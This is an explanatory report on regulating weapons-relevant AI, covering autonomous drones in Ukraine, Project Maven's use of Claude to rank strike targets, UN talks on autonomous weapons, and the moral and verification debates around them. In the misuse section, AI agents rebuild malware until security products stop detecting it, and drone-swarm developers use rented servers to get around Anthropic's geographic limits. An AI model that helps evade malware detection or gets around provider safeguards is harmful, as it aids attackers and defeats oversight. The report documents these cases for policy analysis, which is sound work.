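# Rules for weapons-relevant AI and the ethics of releasing powerful models

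## What makes an AI model relevant to weapons

Weapons-relevant AI is artificial intelligence that operates a weapon, supports decisions to use force, or helps someone build or carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Much of it starts as ordinary software. A model trained to write code, summarise documents or recognise objects in pictures can be useful to a hospital, an army or a criminal. Governments try to limit the military and criminal uses through treaty talks, military directives, procurement contracts, civil AI laws and export controls (laws requiring a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons). Developers limit them by deciding who gets a model and on what terms. Government and developer decisions affect one another. For example, if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a clause in a military contract that forbids certain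 uses of it becomes much less effective.

A technology is dual-use, or "mixed-use", when it serves both civilian and military or harmful purposes. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), a study of research funding in Estonia, treats dual-use as relational, meaning that it depends on what the technology can do, on the organisation that holds it and on the problem at hand. For example, the Ukrainian engineer Yaroslav Azhnyuk started Petcube, a company whose AI cameras let owners watch their pets and throw them treats, and turned to image recognition for attack drones after Russia's invasion in 2022, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier dual-use technologies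 because it both spreads widely and has destructive potential. Railways spread widely but had no destructive potential, while nuclear technology is highly destructive but kept relatively secure by governments.

### Three routes from a general model to a weapon

AI can operate the weapon itself. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In the wreckage, Ukrainian investigators found a small commercial computer made by the US chip company Nvidia, along with unencrypted object-recognition code that was still readable (Katola,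 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). Such wreckage is good evidence of what the drone could do, but weaker evidence of what it did in its last seconds.

With many Ukrainian drones, an operator marks a target and software keeps the drone on course if Russian jamming cuts the link. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes this function as target lock. Because a person has selected the target, such a drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the difference is small. Azhnyuk told NPR that software like his can navigate, choose a target or fly toward one without a human. He also stressed that it has little in common with the AI that runs in large data centres, so restrictions on the release of the largest models do little about drones of this type.

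Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, is an example of AI that supports human decisions on force. It began in 2017 to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes the current system as an overlay that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, then gives a commander options for a strike. By the time US strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Maven included Claude, a general-purpose language model from the US company Anthropic. The system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and recommended weapons, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, which draws on reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian. US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

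The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but how much control this gives them depends on the time and information they have. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. She describes an artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one soldier's experience, and the software's capacity alone did not set the pace of the campaign, which settled at 300 to 500 targets a day according to a think-tank count cited by Newsmax. Still, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September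 2026 said human approval may not be enough to ensure human control.

A model can also help a person prepare or carry out an attack. In a cyber attack, the model's output is itself software, so an attacker can use it immediately. Someone planning a biological or chemical attack still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and how much a model helps such an attacker has to be measured. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, which the company calls GTG-20006, that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself) checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.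 The stolen material included a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) had described this method a year earlier and attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By 2026, Anthropic had found the method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. The company selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

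Makers of conventional weapons get similar help. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* counts six cases in the same Anthropic report, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Anthropic's coding tool in place of software engineers to write guidance code, and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A Russian team, probably freelancers, worked on a swarm of attack drones. According to LB.ua's *Росіяни використали Claude для створення системи автономного рою ударних дронів* (2026), the team built a compact language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base, and its software included "person" as a category of target. It is unclear whether the swarm ever worked, but if it did, a general model helped to build an autonomous weapon that did not need that model to fly.

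Official definitions cover only some of these cases. US submissions to the United Nations define lethal autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven falls outside that definition because an officer approves the strike, while critics say that naval mines and heat-seeking missiles may fall inside it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider test, which would require extra oversight for any system that cannot function without machine learning, carries the risks peculiar to machine learning, and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human overseer. This test would cover Maven but not a hacker's coding assistant.

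### Model weights and why software resists control

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as the Llama models of the US company Meta. A hosted model, such as Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The provider can therefore watch for misuse and close accounts. LB.ua reports that Anthropic blocked nine accounts it had linked to the drone swarm, but that the project had begun in about May 2026 and its developers had used commercial virtual servers to get around the company's geographical limits. The developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to close. *Forbidden Science* (2025)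 notes that the Chinese military adapted Llama for command and control, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues list an American system with a similar purpose, Defense Llama. There are also intermediate forms between open-weight and hosted models, such as access for vetted users only.

Arms control has worked best on things that inspectors can find and measure. In a comparison of AI with earlier arms control, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that civilian nuclear power uses low-enriched uranium, while a weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Satellites can photograph missile launchers, and inspectors can count them. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied almost for free. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If a developer withdraws a published model from its website, the copies people have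 already downloaded still work.

Outside observers also cannot see how an AI model is being used. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI models with nuclear weapons, whose effects can be tangibly demonstrated. A drone on target lock and an autonomous drone may look identical in flight. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could examine the wreckage, but they would have learned much less from it if the Russians had encrypted the code. Similarly, a command post's log can show the same entry whether an officer studied the evidence for a target or approved it without doing so.

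Finally, the same model weights serve both civilian and military purposes. NDTV's *Let AI Do It* points out that the Claude behind Maven is the one its readers use to write e-mails. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes from this overlap that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". That is right about the weights of a general model but too strong for finished weapons. The Russian swarm team improved its vision software with combat footage from Ukraine in which objects were labelled friend or foe, which an office assistant does not need. Scheffran's chapter in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) also observes that civilian products are not optimised for military tasks. A rule can apply to the military parts of a system, or to an act such as approving a strike, even if nobody can sort the weights into civilian and military ones.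 Chips are also physical and offer another point of control, though an imperfect one. Ruberry notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

### International humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, already applies to AI in war. It consists mainly of the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols of 1977, and customary rules. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying a target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian. These duties fall on states, armed groups and individuals, never on machines.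 Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, notes that this law, not domestic legislation, covers AI in military operations. Ordinary criminal law applies to a criminal who hacks a company in peacetime. International talks continue on whether autonomous weapons need their own treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Much of that dispute is about whether a machine can tell civilians from combatants as reliably as a soldier can.

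A strike in Syria in 2019 shows how hard it can be to establish whether anyone has broken these duties. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, recounts that during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and says that they were farm labourers on their way home. The law bound the commander throughout, but the US military was judging its own conduct. It rejected Barakat's claim, then opened a second review after journalists investigated, and never released the results.

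### Five questions for judging a rule

A rule is binding if some body can impose a legal consequence for breaching it. Declarations, principles and pledges that carry no such consequence are non-binding commitments. Cheverton similarly distinguishes "hard regulation", which a government organisation enforces, from voluntary codes. The difference is often unclear in official texts, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that most frameworks in this field offer broad principles, such as human oversight, without concrete mechanisms or metrics. It helps to ask who is bound, what conduct the text defines, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach and who is exempt.

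Take an invented principle: "AI shall be used responsibly." A version that somebody could enforce, also invented, is much longer:

"The armed forces may not use software that recommends targets until the Defence Testing Office certifies that the software labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military in imagery from the region where it will be used. An officer who approves a strike on a recommended target must record the evidence they examined. The Armed Forces Inspector, who answers to parliament, reviews these records every three months and suspends any software in use without a certificate. An officer who orders the use of uncertified software, or approves a strike on a recommended target without recording the evidence, commits a disciplinary offence. Systems that intercept incoming missiles are exempt."

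| Question | "AI shall be used responsibly" | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody in particular | Military units and the officers who approve strikes |
| What conduct does it define? | None, since "responsibly" has no test | Using uncertified software; approving a strike without a record |
| Who checks? | Nobody | The Testing Office before use, the Inspector afterwards |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing | Suspension of the software; disciplinary proceedings |
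| Who is exempt? | Unclear, so anyone can claim to be | Missile-defence systems |

The rule passes the test but still has weaknesses. The threshold of 1 in 1,000 is arbitrary, and setting a defensible one would require both military and ethical judgement. The demand for imagery from the region of use is better justified, because, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, a targeting model trained on forest scenes may misidentify vehicles in a desert. The rule does not apply to the software's supplier, to foreign armies or to private individuals with a downloaded model. An army could also stretch the exemption by describing a new system as missile defence. The record-keeping requirement is probably the weakest part, because an officer in a hurry could paste the same sentence into hundreds of entries, and the Inspector would notice only by comparing the entries with one another or with the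 time the officer spent on each target.

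## International talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

Most international work on autonomous weapons takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. States adopted this treaty in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The prohibitions are in protocols attached to the convention, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

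The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal that the other 127 support. According to *UN* (2025) by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, a handful of military powers that invest in these weapons, most notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block treaty negotiations. Governments that prefer to keep the talks within the convention, such as India and South Korea, reply that it is valuable because the major military powers belong to it.

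A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. Despite the name, it is a meeting of national delegations, open to all parties. The group can draft texts and make recommendations, but only the parties can open treaty negotiations or adopt a protocol.

### What the expert group agreed

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them. None of the principles defines or prohibits autonomous weapons. The group's 2023 report was more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, to train operators, and not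 to deploy a system that cannot comply with international law.

Later in 2023, the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same document. Over the next three years, the group met for a total of 30 days and worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

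The elements begin with a definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. Before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch stated his reading of the definition for the record, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. In his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. It excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", by which he meant targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves picked out, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the system only a category, such as tanks, and the system decides which tanks to attack, it is an autonomous weapon.

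On this reading, the definition still excludes the Ukrainian drones with target lock, but it would cover the Russian swarm, whose target categories include "person", if the swarm worked. Türkiye recorded its view that the definition is descriptive and leaves later definitions open.

In den Bosch summarised the rest a week later at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine transcript. The elements affirm that international humanitarian law and its prohibitions apply. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with that law, and specify how people exercise them. They also set out measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. France's delegate described a two-tier structure, under which states would prohibit some systems and regulate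 others. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) also notes restrictions on systems that cannot comply with international law. Such restrictions add little to existing law, under which a weapon that its users cannot direct at military targets is already unlawful.

The draft of July 2026 had been stronger. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commented on that draft, singled out four provisions to keep:

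- the definition;
- a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- a requirement for human judgement and control, with specific measures for putting it into practice;
- duties to test the weapons in realistic and varied conditions and to make sure that they identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably.

Several of these were changed or removed. On 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria regretted the removal, noting that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Switzerland called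 the new draft a minimum and warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution would be untenable.

The text was diluted further, and both countries accepted the report the next day. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Brazil complained that the final text omitted references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and that it no longer recognised the prohibition of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. In den Bosch's summary mentions a softer requirement, that it must be possible to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. They had a bargaining advantage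 because a state satisfied with existing law loses little if the group fails to agree, while a state that wants a treaty would have lost the only text on which to base one.

The wording on human control changed too. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that in June 2025 the United States objected to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a new term that existing law did not require. It also opposed treating judgment and control as a single package. The phrase was still in the draft in March 2026. The final text refers to "control and human judgment" and explains how the two relate, which the American delegate called a critical advance. Italy understands that people can exercise them directly or indirectly, and Türkiye stated that they should not be read as requiring constant direct control. An officer who sets an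 area and a time limit and then leaves the weapon to search for targets could probably claim to meet this standard.

The elements are not yet binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations and that the word "must" refers only to duties a state already has. Panama, which wanted a much stronger text, also described them as non-binding.

### The Seventh Review Conference

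The parties met from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. They finished early on Saturday 21 November with a new mandate for the expert group, covering 2027 and 2028. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group will continue developing an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 it is expected to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

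The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument but agreed to "develop" one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Negotiation would have implied that states intended to produce an agreement they could sign. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate.

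*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the mandate a "significant achievement". She also acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered-down and complained that delegations had shut civil society and observers out of many discussions. Because of disputes over procedure, the conference never formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols.

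Reports of the talks cite several counts of supportive states, which measure different things.

| Count | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 120, May 2025 | Countries that support calls to negotiate a treaty | Human Rights Watch |
| 76, September 2026 | States ready to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention | Human Rights Watch |
| 163, October 2026 | States behind a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee | A News, citing the Red Cross |
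| More than 95, November 2026 | Countries that expressed support for a treaty at the Review Conference | A News, citing Stop Killer Robots |

The 163 states called for the negotiation of "an instrument" on autonomous weapons, which need not be binding, so a government can support the resolution without wanting a treaty. They voted in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and is open to all 193 UN members, whereas only the convention's parties take decisions in Geneva. The full General Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December, and its count can differ. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted an earlier resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 states abstaining. That resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, but it did not oblige any state to change its weapons.

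States that want a treaty have other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the 128 parties, or 65, can have a conference called on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, and the figure had reached 70 by September. Panama suggested exploring this article, although adopting a protocol at such a conference would probably still need consensus. States could also negotiate elsewhere, for example in the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Campaigners and sympathetic governments negotiated outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia, China and India never joined that treaty.

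### What the main players want

Russia argues that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide how to exercise it. It also considers work in any other forum counterproductive. Keeping the talks in the current forum would preserve Russia's veto.

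The United States also opposes new binding rules because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. But it wants to work out in detail how that law applies and which measures help armed forces comply. In September its delegate asked for a mandate of several years, more sessions, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. He said the group had run out of time to discuss the review of modified weapons. This approach could produce a modest agreement, but a state could also use it to postpone a treaty indefinitely.

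Human Rights Watch accuses Israel, among other states, of blocking negotiations. In earlier sessions, Israeli delegates argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that the technology can have humanitarian as well as military advantages. India stresses that states face different security conditions and worries that a treaty could stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research. China has said less and committed itself to very little. It supports the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and a mandate that everyone can accept.

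Supporters of a treaty include Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines and South Africa. Austria fears that without common rules every government will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand expects a treaty to strengthen compliance by setting shared obligations and standards. These states generally favour the two tiers and disagree mainly on how long to continue the talks within the convention. South Africa warns against moving the talks elsewhere, while Brazil says that a protocol cannot wait indefinitely. Singapore also hopes for a treaty but thinks a premature one would achieve little if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

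The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Neither the July draft nor In den Bosch's summary of the final elements includes the ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon would have to recognise when a fighter is wounded or surrendering, and so no longer a lawful target. The ICRC also warns that, once such weapons exist, police forces might use them and criminals might acquire them.

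For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their use or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. The December 2025 rolling text still contained this restriction, but the July draft dropped it.

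### The moral arguments

Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons make it too hard to hold anyone responsible for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists this "erosion of accountability" alongside unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and algorithmic bias. The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), starting from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks people who have surrendered. The programmers did not send it into battle and may have warned that it could make such mistakes. The commander who sent it could not control or foresee this particular choice. The machine cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use the weapon if nobody can fairly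 take the blame.

The weak point in Sparrow's argument is his claim about the commander. An officer who fires a weapon knowing that its effects are unpredictable risks other people's lives, and we ordinarily blame people for that, as we blame a reckless driver for a death even though he did not choose the victim. States can also write rules that name a responsible officer for every deployment, and a state owes reparation for its forces' violations whether or not a court convicts an individual. In Sparrow's defence, blaming an officer whose superiors ordered him to use an approved weapon could be scapegoating. Prosecutors would also struggle to convict an officer for recklessness, since war crimes usually require intent or knowledge. The responsibility gap is real in criminal law, but lawmakers could narrow it considerably. It is a better argument for strict rules on deployment than for banning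 every autonomous weapon.

The argument from unpredictability is more practical. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Military lawyers judge whether civilian harm is excessive for a particular attack at a particular time, which is difficult to do in advance when nobody knows the attack's details. It gets harder as the weapon covers a larger area, a longer time and a wider range of targets. A system that shoots down missiles over the open sea for ten minutes is fairly predictable, but one that looks for trucks around a town for a day is not. The argument supports the Red Cross's division between weapons to prohibit and weapons to restrict, though it may weaken as the technology improves.

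The argument from dignity applies to autonomous weapons regardless of their error rate. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine with no understanding of death should not hold the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person is entitled to have another human being consider whether to kill them, and a machine that matches them to a target profile treats them as an object. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the Red Cross have called such weapons "morally repugnant".

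Critics answer that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and that the person who fires it often does not know who they will be. They add that a soldier who kills out of hatred shows no respect for dignity. For someone who judges weapons by their results, a machine that killed half as many civilians would be clearly preferable. The dispute is about whether how a decision to kill is made matters in itself. If it does, there is a case for prohibiting weapons that target people even if they become more accurate than soldiers. That argument gives little reason to prohibit an autonomous weapon that attacks empty missile launchers.

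Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has identified a target, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It does not act out of anger or revenge, and it can combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin presents this as a research aim and does not claim that current weapons achieve it. Public information often does not show how much a human was involved in an attack, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable error rate for autonomous weapons to compare with that of soldiers.

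A lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. If an army carries out 100 strikes and 10% hit civilians, 10 strikes are unlawful or mistaken. If a cheaper autonomous weapon reduces the rate to 5% but leads the army to carry out 300 strikes, 15 are. Arkin's argument therefore needs an assumption about how many more attacks armies will make once each one requires fewer people. Language models allowed Maven to process more targets, which suggests that this effect could be large, although Maven still has human approval.

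Some argue that existing law suffices, which is a separate claim from the one that machines err less. They point out that international humanitarian law applies to any technology and already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The United States argued that adding vague terms such as "human control" could make the law less clear. But existing law mostly leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and it contains no specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. General rules can apply to a weapon and still leave good reasons for a special treaty on it. In 1995, for example, the parties adopted a protocol against blinding lasers, although the laws of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

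### Declarations and summits

Separate talks produce non-binding commitments on military AI in general, including systems such as Maven that advise people and so fall outside the Geneva definition. In February 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states, but not China or Russia, have since endorsed. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this passage from the revised text of November 2023.

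Also in February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The first, in The Hague, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its commitment to principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

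These texts have some practical use because they cover the software that recommends targets as well as the weapon, and governments can agree on them much faster than on a protocol. An army that takes the American declaration seriously has a list of things to check, which it can turn into orders through its own directives. But no outside body checks whether signatories keep their promises, and a government can decline to sign the next text when its policy changes. The falling number of signatures suggests that even non-binding commitments have become harder for the major powers to accept.

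### Is the deadlock a prisoner's dilemma?

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" in which they want responsible limits on military AI but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. Game theory can be used to test this explanation with numbers. In a simple example, two rival states must each choose between restraint and deploying autonomous weapons. The invented figures below show how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

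| | Rival shows restraint | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **We show restraint** | 3 | 1 |
| **We deploy** | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If its rival deploys, the state gets 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. Deploying is better in both cases, so both states deploy and get 2 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each state gains by breaking its promise, even if it trusts the other to keep its word.

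Now suppose that deploying alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because it provokes allies or brings little military advantage. If the rival shows restraint, restraint brings 3 and deploying brings 2.5, so neither state has a reason to abandon joint restraint. But if the rival deploys, deploying still brings 2 and restraint only 1, so joint deployment is stable too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will show restraint.

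If *p* is the probability that the rival shows restraint, then restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and deployment is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is greater than 2/3. A state that thinks its rival has a 60% chance of keeping an agreement should deploy, even though it would prefer an agreement that both sides kept. Reliable verification could raise its confidence above 2/3.

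Verification can also turn the first game into the second. In the original example, if inspectors have a 75% chance of catching a secret deployment, and the rival then deploys quickly enough to leave both states with 2, a cheater can expect 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. That is less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint. Any chance of detection above 50% makes cheating unattractive. Inspections also help the honest state, which can expect 1.75 instead of 1 when its rival cheats. With these figures, it needs to be only a little more than one-third confident that its rival will show restraint. The calculation would fail if the secret deployment won the war before the rival could respond.

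The game that describes the real talks probably depends on the weapon. A weapon with unpredictable effects is of limited use to its own commander, so a state loses little by giving it up. Blinding lasers were similar, and states banned them. Drones that can find their own targets when the enemy jams radio links are much more valuable, as the war in Ukraine shows, and the payoff of 4 is plausible for them. Russia's statements do not fit either table well. If Russia believes that autonomous weapons reduce harm and that additional limits have no benefit, it may prefer joint deployment to joint restraint. It would then face no dilemma, and verification alone would not persuade it to accept limits.

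There are also more than two players. In terms of the table, Singapore's warning about a treaty without the most capable states is that the signatories would be in the top right-hand cell, with a payoff of 1. Armed groups can build simple autonomous drones from commercial parts and will not sign a treaty. But many states have no programme of their own and no rival likely to attack them with these weapons. They give up little by supporting a treaty, which may help explain why so many do.

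### Why verification is difficult

An inspector of autonomous weapons would have to find out what a drone's software allows it to do, because under In den Bosch's reading the definition depends on that capability. A drone might require an operator's approval for every attack on the day of the inspection, and a software update could remove that requirement the next morning. The army could update thousands of drones at once without building a new factory or test range that satellites could photograph.

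Inspectors could learn more from the source code and the training data, but states have strong reasons to withhold them. An enemy who knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its tanks accordingly. Türkiye said in September that nobody should read the expert group's report as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Foreign inspectors would also have little to inspect if each state chose its own forms of control, as Russia thinks it should.

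Full access would still leave some uncertainty. Engineers usually cannot tell from a trained model's parameters how it will behave in every situation, so they have to test it. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000, they need about 3,000 independent tests with no mistakes. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar type of civilian vehicle could change the error rate.

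Some rules would be easier to check because they concern hardware. A weapon that can home in only on military radar emissions cannot search for people, and an inspector can check this by examining its sensor. The ICRC's proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would be easier to verify for such weapons than for drones with ordinary cameras, because a drone that recognises tanks can recognise people after a software change.

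Investigators could also check conduct after an attack. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of how an operator controlled each engagement. A computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from each record, and an altered record would produce a different code. The army would hand over the codes but keep the records secret unless investigators had grounds to ask for one. They could then recalculate the code and check whether it matched. This would expose later tampering, but not an approval that the software itself had entered before the code was calculated. The system would also need a rule requiring armies to keep such records, but the group removed its reference to traceability before it adopted the elements.

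## Rules that armed forces set for themselves

The elements agreed in Geneva are non-binding, so it is mainly up to the armed forces that buy and use weapons to keep them lawful. Their procedures determine who examines a new weapon, who has to approve it and how closely an officer must study a target before an attack.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, China and Russia. The United States and Israel have not, although the US military has conducted legal reviews of its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

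Each state conducts its own reviews. In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham do this work, and the centre described its method in *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016). The lawyers ask:

- whether a specific treaty bans or restricts the weapon;
- whether it causes unnecessary suffering;
- whether soldiers can direct it at a military target;
- whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment;
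- whether the law on such weapons is likely to change.

No international body checks the answers. States rarely publish them, and many parties to the protocol have no known review procedure.

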